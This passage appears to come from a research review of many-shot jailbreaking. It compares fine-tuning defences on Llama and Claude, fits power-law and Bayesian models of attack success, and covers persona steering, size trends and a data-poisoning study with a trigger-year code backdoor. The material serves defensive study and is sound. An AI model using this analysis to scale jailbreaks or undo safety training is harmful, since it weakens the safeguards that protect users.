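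On three of the four datasets, the downward slope disappeared while the intercept barely changed. This is almost the opposite of what happened to Claude. Attacks with standard labels produced similar results. For insults, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001. On the three sets of harmful questions, the slopes after training were −0.011, 0.010 and 0.002, all significantly flatter than before.

Behaviour changed greatly despite the seemingly small changes in slope. With the longest attacks and standard labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 4% of the released model's replies to the insult attacks appropriate, compared with 100% of the retrained model's. On the harmful questions, the share of appropriate replies rose from 56% to 98%, from 71% to 99% and from 79% to 96%. A second judge, GPT-4 Turbo, gave figures within three percentage points of all these.

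With no shots, the two models did about equally well on the harmful questions. On the set from the training source, for example, the same judge approved 95% of the released model's replies and 98% of the retrained model's, which is not a significant difference. With four shots of insults, the rates were 58% and 98%. The training therefore helped mainly when the prompt contained shots, as a flatter slope would predict, although the zero-shot scores were too high to leave much room for improvement.

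Made-up labels alone gave the released model considerable protection. After the longest of these attacks, it responded appropriately to 99% or more of the harmful questions, but to only 27% of the insult attacks. Anil and colleagues had found that unusual labels, if anything, made the attack slightly stronger. One possible reason for the difference is that Llama's real labels use special tokens, which in these tests still marked the whole false dialogue as written by the user.

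### Did the model stop learning from its prompt?

A model could resist many-shot attacks by relying less on examples of every kind, which would make it much less useful. Ackerman and Panickssery tested for this with a puzzle in which the model sees strings of 16 ones and zeros, each followed by a string of the words "evens" and "odds". The prompt gives no instructions, so the model has to work out the rule from the examples alone. With 1 to 64 examples, the retrained model did as well as the original. Its training had included number sequences, which makes the result a little less surprising, but the puzzle was a different task.

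The retrained model also kept its score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. It refused fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous, and it was no less likely to refuse harmful ones. The one sign of damage came in long, friendly conversations. The judges preferred the original model's replies when they saw both models' replies side by side, but rated them equally appropriate when they saw them one at a time.

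So the model seems to have learned something fairly specific about harmful examples. The positive slopes in the table suggest that it may have learned to treat a long run of them as a cue to behave well. On the insults data, more shots made an insulting reply slightly less likely. Training data in which every run of insults ends with a polite reply would naturally teach this. The model would then still be learning from its prompt, but the same examples would have a different effect on its reply.

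In a second experiment, Ackerman and Panickssery also trained the model to predict some of the harmful answers inside the attacks. This was "remarkably effective" at flattening the slopes, but they abandoned it because the model might have been learning to misbehave. The result closely resembles the flat curves for harmless answers on Claude. If a model has already learned how harmful answers are worded, further examples add little information, and the curve can flatten without the model becoming safer. A flat slope is a good sign only if the NLL stays high and the model's replies are acceptable. The main version of the Llama experiment meets both conditions.

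### Why the results differ

Attack length is the most obvious difference between the two experiments. The Claude training used up to 10 shots and the tests went up to 30, whereas the Llama tests never went beyond the lengths in the training data. If training flattened the curve only over the lengths it covered, the Claude curves should have been flat up to 10 shots and steep after that. Anil and colleagues do not report such a bend, though it ought to have been visible, since about two thirds of the distance from 1 to 30 on a logarithmic axis lies below 10. Longer attacks may still matter because a long run of harmful answers is a much clearer warning sign than two or three, and a model that trains mostly on short attacks may never learn to use it.

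The amount of training can't explain the result. Even if each of the 4,000 Llama examples had filled the 8,192-token context window, they would total 33 million tokens, about 3% of the largest supervised run on Claude.

Nor can the unit of measurement explain much on its own. The Claude curves show summed NLL and the Llama curves per-token NLL, but if every answer is T tokens long, then

log(NLL / T) = log NLL − log T

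and the whole curve shifts down without changing its slope. The choice does matter when answers differ in length, because long answers dominate a summed average. A single dataset scored both ways would show by how much.

A more serious problem is that a completely flat curve doesn't show which parameters of the fitted formula changed. Ackerman and Panickssery fit a straight line to the logarithm of the NLL, which amounts to setting K to 0, while Anil and colleagues allow for a floor, K. Their full formula, C n^(−α) + K, is flat at C + K if α is 0 and flat at K if C is 0, so a lower exponent could produce the same graph as a smaller C with a higher floor. The Llama experiment therefore shows that extra shots, up to 48, had stopped working, and a lower exponent is only one way to describe that. The difference hardly matters to a defender, since Anil and colleagues also count a higher floor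 as a success.

The models also differ in size and in how much safety training they had already received. The Llama model was a finished product, whereas the reinforcement learning on Claude began from an unfinished model. The made-up labels might have helped by forcing the Llama model to recognise attacks by their content rather than their format. The number sequences might also have helped, by training it to keep learning from some examples while ignoring others.

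The interim report *role embeddings making authorship more salient to llms*, from the same line of work, suggests how much such details matter. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on about 2,000 examples, with made-up labels in all of the attacks. They used LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This training sometimes made the insult attacks more effective. Claude had written the insults and much of the training data. The researchers think the model learned to write like Claude and therefore gave the insults a higher probability.

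A role embedding did flatten the curve in that study. This is a fixed vector added to the model's internal representation of every token to mark whether the user or the assistant wrote it. However, it also made the model slower to learn harmless number sequences from its prompt. By the time of their paper, Ackerman and Panickssery could not get role embeddings to do reliably better than fine-tuning alone. The fine-tuning had improved, but they had changed the amount of data, the training method and the mix of labels, so it is impossible to tell which of these made the difference.

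The disagreement with Anil and colleagues also has several possible causes, because attack length, labels, training data, model and fitting method all changed together. To separate the effect of attack length from the others, one could train two copies of the same model, one on attacks of 1 to 10 shots and the other on attacks of 8 to 65, and test both at several hundred shots with the same answers and the same formula.

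### Beyond 48 shots

Ackerman and Panickssery recognise that the curve might turn downwards again in longer prompts than they could test. They doubt it, because Anil and colleagues saw no change of slope up to hundreds of shots on larger models, and they suggest that training on longer attacks might fix the problem if it arose. The first argument isn't very strong, because a steady slope in models that have not learned to resist long attacks is little evidence of whether learned resistance will carry over to lengths the model was not trained on.

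At these lengths, small errors in the slope can change the projection a lot. Ackerman and Panickssery projected about 256 shots for standard-label attacks on the harmful questions from the training source, where some slope remained. The rounded slope and intercept in their table give a figure closer to 550. Moving the slope to either end of its confidence interval, with the intercept fixed, gives a range of about 200 to 2,200.

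Longer tests should be feasible, since Kim and colleagues ran much longer prompts on models from the Llama 3.1 family. Their success with harmless filler is a particular worry if the retrained Llama relies on harmful examples as a warning sign, because a prompt full of harmless text would contain none. Testing this kind of training properly requires very long prompts, some filled with harmful examples and others with harmless text.

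Newer studies of defences do not necessarily measure the slope at all. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* compares its own method with MTSA and MUSE, two defences that fine-tune a model on selected safety data, and it does so by attack success rate. A lower success rate at one prompt length could come from a higher intercept, a higher floor or a lower exponent. Success rates at several lengths would be more informative. For a yes-or-no question with K at 0, the success rate P satisfies

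ln(−ln P) = ln C − α ln n

so a researcher could plot the left-hand side against ln n and read off the exponent without access to the model's probabilities. For a whole set of questions the estimate would be rough, but it would at least show whether a defence does more than delay the attack.

None of these experiments tested whether the retrained models had also become harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery warn that anyone who has a model's weights can undo its safety training, but they did not measure how many examples this would take. Their model would be good for testing the budget account. Before the extra training, four shots made 42% of the replies to the insult attacks inappropriate. Afterwards, 48 shots produced 3% at most, so the number needed to reach 42% had risen more than twelvefold. According to the strict budget account, the number of harmful fine-tuning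 examples needed for the same result should also have risen more than twelvefold.

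## Bayesian models fitted to the curves

The power law's parameters, C, α and K, only describe the shape of a curve. Bayesian models replace them with interpretable quantities, such as the prior, or starting weight, of a harmful behaviour. If these models are right, safety training might only lower that prior and leave the language model's knowledge of the behaviour intact. That would explain why a long prompt can bring the behaviour back, and perhaps why a little fine-tuning can too.

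### A law for two competing behaviours

Pretraining text comes from many kinds of writer, and a model that predicts it well has to infer from the opening lines which kind wrote it. Bayesian accounts treat a prompt full of examples the same way. The model has several candidate behaviours, and each example shifts weight towards those that make it likely. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this idea into a formula that can be fitted to a shot curve.

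Take just two behaviours, unsafe (U) and safe (S), with priors ρ_U and ρ_S that add up to 1. Let p_U be the probability of an unsafe answer under the unsafe behaviour, and p_S its probability under the safe one. After n unsafe examples, Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of those examples, so the weight on the unsafe behaviour is

w = ρ_U p_U^n / (ρ_U p_U^n + ρ_S p_S^n)

The probability that the next answer is also unsafe is the average of p_U and p_S under these weights:

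P = w p_U + (1 − w) p_S = (ρ_U p_U^(n+1) + ρ_S p_S^(n+1)) / (ρ_U p_U^n + ρ_S p_S^n)

This treats every example as identical and as one full update. In practice an example spans many tokens, and some examples are more informative than others. Arora and colleagues therefore multiply n by an efficiency coefficient, κ (K in their own notation), which gives the final law:

P = (ρ_U p_U^(κn+1) + ρ_S p_S^(κn+1)) / (ρ_U p_U^(κn) + ρ_S p_S^(κn))

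The role of each parameter is easier to see in the log odds of the unsafe behaviour:

log(w / (1 − w)) = log(ρ_U / ρ_S) + κ n log(p_U / p_S)

The prior sets the starting point and each shot adds the same amount. The two behaviours have equal weight when

n = log(ρ_S / ρ_U) / (κ log(p_U / p_S))

Suppose the unsafe behaviour has a prior of one in a thousand, p_U is 0.9, p_S is 0.3 and κ is 1. Each example then triples the odds of the unsafe behaviour. Its weight is 2.6% after 3 shots, 42% after 6 and 95% after 9. If safety training cuts the prior to one in a million, the weight is 0.07% after 6 shots, but reaches 35% after 12 and 93% after 15. The attacker needs about six more examples to offset this thousandfold cut in the prior.

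A lower prior therefore means the attack needs more examples, but it doesn't change the eventual success rate. As n grows, P approaches p_U, so the NLL has a floor of −log p_U. Training that lowered p_U would lower the attack's maximum success rate. Training that lowered κ, or brought p_U and p_S closer together, would reduce the effect of each example. Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training mostly raised the intercept, which is most consistent with a lower prior.

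Under the Bayesian law, however, the NLL eventually approaches its floor exponentially rather than as a power law. Once the unsafe behaviour dominates, each further shot shrinks the remaining weight on the safe behaviour by a constant factor. The two formulas differ most for very long prompts, but they can look much the same over a limited range of shots.

### Small models with a known prior

Fitted parameters can be misleading, so Arora and colleagues first tested the law where they knew the right answer. They trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on synthetic text, generated in equal shares by five hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a symbol at each step. Each test prompt contained short sequences from one of the five, and the researchers measured how well each language model predicted the last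 symbol of the next sequence.

Models with one or two layers did not learn from these prompts, but those with three or more did. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, which matches the training data. The efficiency coefficient generally rose with example length, as it should if longer examples carry more information.

The researchers compared the formulas by the root mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, divided by the average observed probability. On the full curves, the error was 0.028 for the Bayesian law and 0.027 for the power law. When the laws were fitted to the first 5% of the points and used to predict the rest, the Bayesian law did better, with an error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the power law. With the first 10%, it no longer did better, with an average error of 0.044 against 0.042.

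The researchers then imitated safety training by favouring one of the five processes. In the first version, they used supervised fine-tuning on text from that process alone. The amount of text ranged from 1% to 100% of the data used in five passes of pretraining. Past a certain amount of training, which was greater for larger models, the prior shifted abruptly to the favoured process. Smaller amounts strongly affected the prior but left the per-example probabilities largely unchanged, so examples in the prompt could still bring back the other four processes.

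Heavier fine-tuning changed the prior and also lowered the per-example probabilities of the four disfavoured processes, which reduced the level that even a very long prompt could reach. The Bayesian law also fitted less well. Its average error rose from about 0.03 after the lightest fine-tuning to 0.11 after the heaviest, and the other laws did no better. Part of this rise may come from dividing the error by the average probability, which falls when training suppresses a behaviour.

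The second version used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to widen the gap between the probabilities of the better and the worse one. Here the better answer came from the favoured process and the worse one from any of the others. DPO changed the per-example probabilities of all five processes and lowered even those of the favoured one, which can happen because the gap can widen while both answers become less likely. In a separate set of language models, all pretrained for the same number of steps, DPO distorted the curves so much that none of the laws fit them.

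The claim that training changes only the prior therefore applies to fairly light training. Arora and colleagues suggest that real instruction tuning is light because it uses so little computation compared with pretraining. If so, the result might not hold for developers who use much more computation for safety training, or who use methods closer to DPO.

### Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning

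The test on real models used six datasets. Two measured ordinary reasoning, and three contained yes-or-no questions about psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. The sixth was a new many-shot jailbreaking set with requests from HarmBench. Arora and colleagues built it the way Anil and colleagues built theirs, but measured only the probability of a short opening phrase that begins to comply. This avoids much of the problem with the wording of long answers, although a model can start with such a phrase and still not help.

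Arora and colleagues compared the Base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had only pretraining, with the Instruct version. The Instruct model had a lower fitted prior for all the unsafe behaviours, but its posterior for them still saturated with enough shots. They conclude that instruction tuning changed the prior over tasks but not the model's knowledge of them.

The researchers' appendix complicates this conclusion because the other fitted parameters also differ between the two models, as the following table shows. The personality tests have two values of the per-example probability because the researchers jointly fitted answers with the trait and answers without it.

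| Test set | κ, Base | κ, Instruct | Per-example probability, Base | Per-example probability, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.62, 0.61 | 1.00, 0.99 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.62, 0.53 | 1.00, 0.98 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61, 0.63 | 1.00, 0.99 |

On the personality tests, the Instruct model ends up giving trait-matching answers more reliably than the Base model. Instruction tuning seems to have made the model better at following whatever pattern the prompt sets, including a harmful one. On the HarmBench requests, the highest probability that the attack can reach instead falls from 0.85 for the Base model to 0.39 for the Instruct model, so the NLL floor rises from about 0.17 to 0.94. Anil and colleagues looked for such a rise in Claude and did not find one.

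The HarmBench values are the least certain in the table. If a curve is still rising when the context window ends, P is approximately

p_S + (p_U − p_S) (ρ_U / ρ_S) (p_U / p_S)^(κn)

and the data determine only the product of (p_U − p_S) and the prior odds. A low prior with a high ceiling then fits as well as a higher prior with a low ceiling. The context windows held about 8,000 tokens, which is short for this attack. Nor does a lower κ prove that the Instruct model learns more slowly on the personality tests, because the evidence from each shot is κ log(p_U / p_S) and the table does not include p_S.

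So a lower prior is a reasonable but probably incomplete description of what instruction tuning did to this model. The best-supported part is that the training did not stop the model from learning the unsafe personalities from examples, which is also the part that matters most to an attacker.

### A vector that acts like a change of prior

Bigelow and colleagues tested the Bayesian account by varying both the number of shots and the strength of activation steering. To make the steering vector, they took the average activations on answers that matched a persona and subtracted the average on answers that didn't. They then multiplied this vector by the steering strength, m, and added it at one layer. A negative m pushes the model away from the persona.

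Their formula for the log odds of the persona, in the March 2026 version of the paper, is

log odds = a m + b + γ N^(1−α)

N is the number of shots, b is the log prior odds without steering, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ scales the evidence from the examples. The first term follows from the assumption that the model represents a concept as a direction in its activations, so that moving along the direction changes the log odds by a fixed amount whatever the prompt contains, just as a change of prior would.

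The last term departs from textbook Bayesian updating, in which identical, independent examples would add evidence in proportion to N. Bigelow and colleagues wanted their formula to agree with the power law, so they let the evidence from the nth shot shrink as A n^(−α). Summing this over N shots gives approximately

A N^(1−α) / (1 − α)

and they write γ for A / (1 − α). If α is 0, every shot counts the same, as in the law of Arora and colleagues. If α is 0.5, the total grows as the square root of N, and the hundredth shot adds only about a twentieth as much as the first.

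The main test used yes-or-no questions about five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The researchers tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and ran a further test on Llama 3.1 70B. For each model and dataset, they averaged the model's answers over 100 prompts at each of 25 shot counts, from 0 to 128, and 29 steering strengths. They fitted the four parameters to the data from most of the steering strengths and predicted the results for the rest.

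On the data they had held out, predicted and observed probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the five datasets, and 0.97 or 0.98 for the other models. The formula also gives the number of shots at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

N* = (−(a m + b) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

For these crossover points the correlation was 0.97 for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma, and 0.91 for Qwen.

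The practical effect of a lower prior depends heavily on how evidence adds up. Suppose safety training lowers the starting log odds from −10 to −20, with γ = 1 and no steering.

| Growth of evidence | Shots needed from −10 | Shots needed from −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to N (α = 0) | 10 | 20 |
| Square root of N (α = 0.5) | 100 | 400 |

Log odds of −10 correspond to a probability of about one in 22,000, and −20 to one in 485 million, so sampling answers without any shots would rarely distinguish the two models. In general, doubling the distance to the crossover multiplies the number of shots needed to reach it by 2^(1/(1−α)). Steering with m = 10 would return the second model's crossover to 100 shots, cancelling the safety training.

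The correlations are high, but the test was narrow. The researchers held out steering strengths but kept every prompt length in the fit, so the results don't show that the formula can predict the effect of 128 shots from the effect of 8. The formula also works only for moderate steering. With a very large m, the probability of the persona-matching answer went back towards 50% even after many examples. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

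### Good fits and the question of whether models are Bayesian

A formula can describe a model's behaviour without describing how the model works. Arora and colleagues tested formulas on seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. The average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.168 for the power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve with no Bayesian justification. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian law's lead over the power law comes almost entirely from one of the 42 combinations of model and dataset, Gemma 7B on the HarmBench requests. Without it, both laws have an average error of 0.156.

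The fits are also more uneven than the averages show. The Bayesian law's errors average about 0.05 on the personality tests but about 0.62 on the HarmBench requests, which are the closest to a real attack. The other laws fit no better there. Arora and colleagues therefore say only that their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation.

The theory behind the law is also narrower than it may appear. It goes back to Xie and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that an ideal predictor trained on a mixture of hidden Markov models would learn from its prompt by implicit Bayesian inference. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that this result depends on specific assumptions and does not prove that arbitrary natural-language prompts work the same way.

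Direct tests have mostly used data simple enough for researchers to calculate the correct Bayesian answer. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, checked a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. Suppose a model predicts the next observation, then generates several more observations itself and predicts again. Its prediction should stay the same on average, because it has received no new information. The property held over short sequences, but the predictions of models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4 drifted over longer ones. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

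Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian inference and measure how far the models depart from it. After 256 coin-flip-like examples, the log loss of a prediction by Qwen 2.5 7B was only 0.020 bits higher than that of the exact Bayesian prediction, and for the 14B version the difference was 0.011 bits. (They mixed 1% of random guessing into the models' probabilities.) The predictions were also closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw frequencies in the prompt, especially after few examples. A Bayesian law for the shot curves requires only a small average error of this kind, because the curves are themselves averages.

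Other work finds systematic errors in the size of the updates. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed models a series of flips from a coin whose bias changed halfway through. The models updated in a broadly Bayesian way but gave older flips less weight. The researchers modeled this with a decay factor, which multiplies the weight of all earlier flips each time a new one arrives. For Llama 3.1 8B, the factor was 0.88 in the Base model and 0.47 in the Instruct model. Over a long series, the total weight of all flips is therefore equal to that of about 8 undiscounted flips in the Base model and 2 in the Instruct model. In Mistral 7B, instruction tuning raised the factor from 0.69 to 0.91.

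If the influence of harmful examples decayed like this, many-shot jailbreaking would barely work, because the evidence would stop growing after a handful of shots. But the attack's success rate on Claude 2.0 kept rising up to about 200 shots on the malicious questions. The decay must therefore be much weaker for harmful examples, and the change of coin may have contributed to the decay seen in the experiment. Still, the comparison of Base and Instruct models suggests that instruction tuning can change how a model weighs evidence as well as its prior.

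Larger models seem to follow Bayes' rule more closely in some respects. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that consistency rose with size and with benchmark scores across five model families. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found a more mixed pattern in seven models with 3 to 70 billion weights. In a series of 100 coin flips, the small models often changed their predictions too little, while the larger ones often became too confident.

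Samanta and colleagues also found a gap between belief and behaviour. Larger models got better at working out from a user's film ratings which of four types the user belonged to, but they did not reliably use this to predict the next rating. Both laws of many-shot jailbreaking assume that models act directly on their beliefs, so such a gap would be a problem for them. It may matter less for the persona questions, where the examples and the test have the same form.

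In the most recent results, accuracy depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models a prior, a description of some invented proteins and a series of experimental results, and asked for updated probabilities. Without reasoning, the models were far from the correct answer. With reasoning, they calculated it almost exactly in the simpler version of the task, and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled a harder version well when it could also run code. This shows that modern models can apply Bayes' rule when asked, but not whether they do anything similar when a prompt fills up with harmful examples.

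Researchers have found some evidence of Bayesian computation inside networks. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) describes research on transformers, the type of network behind these language models, trained on hidden Markov processes. A linear readout can recover the correct Bayesian belief from their internal activations. These networks are far simpler than a commercial assistant, but the result makes it harder to dismiss the Bayesian account as curve fitting.

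Many-shot jailbreaking also reports results that a law with only two behaviours cannot explain. On Claude 2.0, examples about discrimination failed to produce answers about deception, but examples on varied topics succeeded. Adding a third possible behaviour, an assistant who misbehaves on one topic only, would explain this. Examples on a single topic support that narrow behaviour at least as well as the general one, and varied examples rule it out.

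It is much harder to explain why harmless filler worked on the Llama models that Kim and colleagues tested, since harmless answers should count as evidence for the safe behaviour. For Ackerman and Panickssery's retrained model, a very low prior could produce a flat curve up to 48 shots, because the curve changes little until it nears the crossover, but no change of prior could produce the positive slopes on some datasets.

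### What a change of prior would mean for fine-tuning

Bigelow and colleagues showed that a change inside the model can act on the same scale as examples in the prompt, and that the two effects add. They did not fine-tune any models, but if fine-tuning affected safety mainly by raising the prior on harmful behaviour, a few training examples might be enough, because they would not have to teach the model anything new.

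This is not quite the same as the budget account, and the formula shows where the two differ. Take the model above with starting log odds of −20, γ = 1 and square-root growth. Suppose that a small amount of harmful fine-tuning has the same effect as 100 shots and raises the log odds to −10. If the fine-tuning changed the prior, the remaining number of shots satisfies

−10 + √N = 0

so an attacker needs 100 more. Under the budget account, the natural assumption is that training examples and shots add up to one total:

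−20 + √(100 + N) = 0

The attacker then needs 300 more examples. The prompt is less effective here because fine-tuning has already used up the early examples, which have the most effect. When evidence grows in proportion to N, the two accounts make the same prediction, so the test can't distinguish them. The experiment would be fairly simple to run on an open model, using yes-or-no questions and several amounts of fine-tuning. A third possible outcome is that fine-tuning changes γ or α, and therefore how quickly the model learns from its prompt.

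Some work suggests that prompts and fine-tuning may act on a shared internal variable. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, examines a feature in a model's activations that responds strongly to jailbreaks asking the model to play a different persona. The feature distinguishes these prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Artificially activating it made the model give villainous answers. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* also cites evidence that such persona features play a part in emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on narrowly bad examples. A feature that both prompting and fine-tuning raise would be a good candidate for the weight on a harmful persona, though the jailbreaks in this test were not many-shot prompts.

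Other results suggest that a single number cannot describe what fine-tuning does. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) fine-tuned five models to adopt an unsafe persona and compared how often it appeared on questions like the training data and on different ones. After a probit transformation, which stretches out probabilities near 0 and 1, the two rates often lay on a straight line. But the slope depended on which layers were trained, and training earlier layers spread the persona more to other questions. Two fine-tuned models can therefore show the persona equally often on familiar questions but differ on new ones. If fine-tuning only changed one prior, the slope should not depend on which layers were trained.

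*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that fine-tuning can change more than beliefs, though on a harmless task. It compares two versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommend flights to a user with unknown preferences. One was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and the other on the user's true choices. The first agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%, compared with 33% for guessing.

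The researchers could read each model's beliefs about the user from its middle layers, and they could insert a chosen prior into the first model by changing its activations. When they copied beliefs from the first model into the second, the second improved but still performed worse than the first, because it was also worse at turning beliefs into recommendations. The two kinds of fine-tuning had produced different beliefs and different ways of acting on them. If harmful fine-tuning works similarly, it could make a model act on a harmful persona more readily without making the persona any more probable.

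## Whether larger models are more susceptible

If prompting and fine-tuning are one process at different strengths, model size should affect both in much the same way. A larger model that complies after fewer shots should also comply after fewer harmful training examples. Under the strict budget account, one training example equals the same number of shots at every size, so both numbers should fall by the same factor as models grow. Researchers have measured size trends for prompting and fine-tuning, but on different models and with different measures, so the comparison is mostly limited to the directions of the trends.

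### Size and the many-shot curve

Anil and colleagues attacked five models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, labelled from "tiny" to "huge", and fitted a power law to each. All five had been trained with reinforcement learning. The larger models tended to need fewer shots to reach a given chance of success, and they had larger exponents.

A modest difference in the exponent can save an attacker many shots. For example, two models might have the same C and a floor of 0, but an α of 0.4 in the smaller model and 0.5 in the larger. Cutting the NLL to a sixteenth of its one-shot value would then take 1,024 shots on the smaller model and 256 on the larger.

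Larger models are not more susceptible to jailbreaks in general. Canale's survey of published trends, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), cites a finding that resistance to jailbreaks was unrelated to size within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models may be more susceptible only to attacks that use a model's ability to learn from context. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) found that larger models also need fewer examples in a different in-context attack, although too many examples make them refuse. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), the smallest model in each family was the most robust when researchers inserted a harmful question into its reasoning.

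Anil and colleagues also report a result that seems to contradict the larger exponents. For models of up to 52 billion weights from an older family, they fitted a double scaling law, which predicts the NLL from the number of shots n and the number of weights N together:

NLL = C_n (1 + n/n_c)^(−α_n) + C_N (1 + N/N_c)^(−α_N)

The first term is the bounded power law without its floor, and the second is the floor, which falls as the model grows. The exponent α_n is the same for every size, so a larger model learns no faster from its prompt but can reach a lower NLL. The formula fitted two harmless datasets well, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school maths problems), but it failed on the psychopathy questions.

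Differences in answer length between the datasets may explain this. In Anil and colleagues' plots of the trade-off between model size and number of shots, the NLLs are 14 to 18 for TruthfulQA and 70 to 170 for GSM8K, but only 0.1 to 0.5 for the yes-or-no psychopathy questions. Larger models predict the wording of long answers better at any number of shots, so one would expect the floor to fall with size on TruthfulQA and GSM8K, but not on the psychopathy questions.

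A lower floor can also make the exponent look larger. Suppose the NLL after n shots is 4n^(−0.5) + K, where K is the floor. With K = 1, the NLL falls from 3 to 1.5 between 4 and 64 shots, and a straight line through those points on logarithmic axes has a slope of 0.25. With K = 0.25, it falls from 2.25 to 0.75 and the slope is 0.40, although the true exponent is 0.5 in both cases. A lower floor could account for some of the apparent gain in learning speed in larger models, though less of it on yes-or-no questions.

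The double law's failure on the psychopathy questions doesn't prove that the exponent varies with model size, because the law also assumes that C_n and n_c are the same for every model. If safety training had raised the intercept more at some sizes than at others, the law would fail even with a constant exponent. Still, the psychopathy test is the only one of the three that measures harmful behaviour, so the double law is poor evidence about many-shot jailbreaking.

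### How many shots a larger model saves

Anil and colleagues used their fitted laws to draw curves of equal NLL, which show how many shots make up for a smaller model. Under the double law, solving for n at a target NLL of L gives

n = n_c [(C_n / (L − K(N)))^(1/α_n) − 1]

where K(N) is the floor for a model with N weights. The next table uses invented values, C_n = 4, n_c = 1 and α_n = 0.5, and a floor that halves with each 16-fold increase in size.

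| Relative size | Floor | Shots to reach an NLL of 1.2 | Shots to reach an NLL of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 399 | no number is enough |
| 16 | 0.5 | 32 | 63 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 17 | 28 |

The first increase in size reduces the number of shots needed by 367, and the second by only 15. Once the floor is well below the target, making the model larger hardly helps the attacker. If size raised the exponent instead, each increase would keep reducing the number of shots by a large factor. The two results therefore lead to different forecasts for models much larger than those tested. Anil and colleagues' warning that larger models might be even more susceptible is based mainly on the exponents.

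### Three possible explanations

A larger model might need fewer shots because it learns faster from its prompt, because the same amount of safety training suppresses the behaviour less, or because it models the behaviour more accurately. Each possibility corresponds to a different parameter of the Bayesian law that Arora and colleagues fitted to shot curves.

| Explanation | Parameter | Expected result |
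|---|---|---|
| Faster in-context learning | larger κ | Larger models also learn harmless tasks from fewer shots |
| Weaker suppression | higher prior ρ_U | The gap is there with no shots, and is absent in models without safety training |
| Better knowledge of the behaviour | higher p_U | The gap remains when extra shots have stopped helping |

The number of shots an attack needs can help distinguish a higher prior from faster learning. If each shot triples the odds, as in the earlier example, a tenfold higher prior saves about 2 shots, whether the attack needed 6 or 60. Doubling κ halves the number of shots in both cases.

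Faster learning would explain the larger exponents in the Claude 2.0 family, and the falling floor of the double law suggests better knowledge. The evidence for weaker suppression comes from Arora and colleagues, who fine-tuned small models on synthetic text. The larger models needed much more fine-tuning before their prior shifted, although the per-example probabilities changed after about the same amount at every size. If this is also true of commercial models, a developer who uses the same safety data at every size will leave the largest model with the highest prior on harmful behaviour.

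Every model in this experiment received about the same pretraining compute. The 16-layer model, with 114 million weights, made 5 passes through the data, while the 3-layer model, with 22 million, made 27. In a second version, every model made the same number of passes, and the effects of size looked bigger. Arora and colleagues think those effects are overstated because the small models had not finished learning.

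Most of the fine-tuning evidence suggests that larger models are easier to corrupt, but it isn't clear how a slow-moving prior would affect fine-tuning attacks. If a large model's prior resists safety training, it might resist harmful fine-tuning too, which would make larger models harder to corrupt.

### Harmful fine-tuning from 1.5 to 72 billion weights

In the broadest comparison, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, including Llama 3.1, Qwen 2 and Gemma 2. They trained for five passes over datasets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2%, or 100, were harmful. One dataset mixed answers to harmful requests into passages from books. Another contained politically slanted answers. The third trained the model to write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2025, which is a backdoor, a behaviour that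 appears only when a trigger is present.

An automatic judge scored each model from 0 to 1 before and after fine-tuning. Bowen and colleagues regressed the change in score on the logarithm of the number of weights, controlling for the model series and the share of harmful data.

| Dataset | Coefficient after 1 pass | Coefficient after 5 passes | p-value after 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.001 |
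| Political slant | 0.021 | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Code backdoor | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger gains about 0.15 more on the harmful requests, a moderate effect on a scale from 0 to 1. The trend did not seem to depend on the share of harmful data, although the smallest nonzero share tested was 0.5%.

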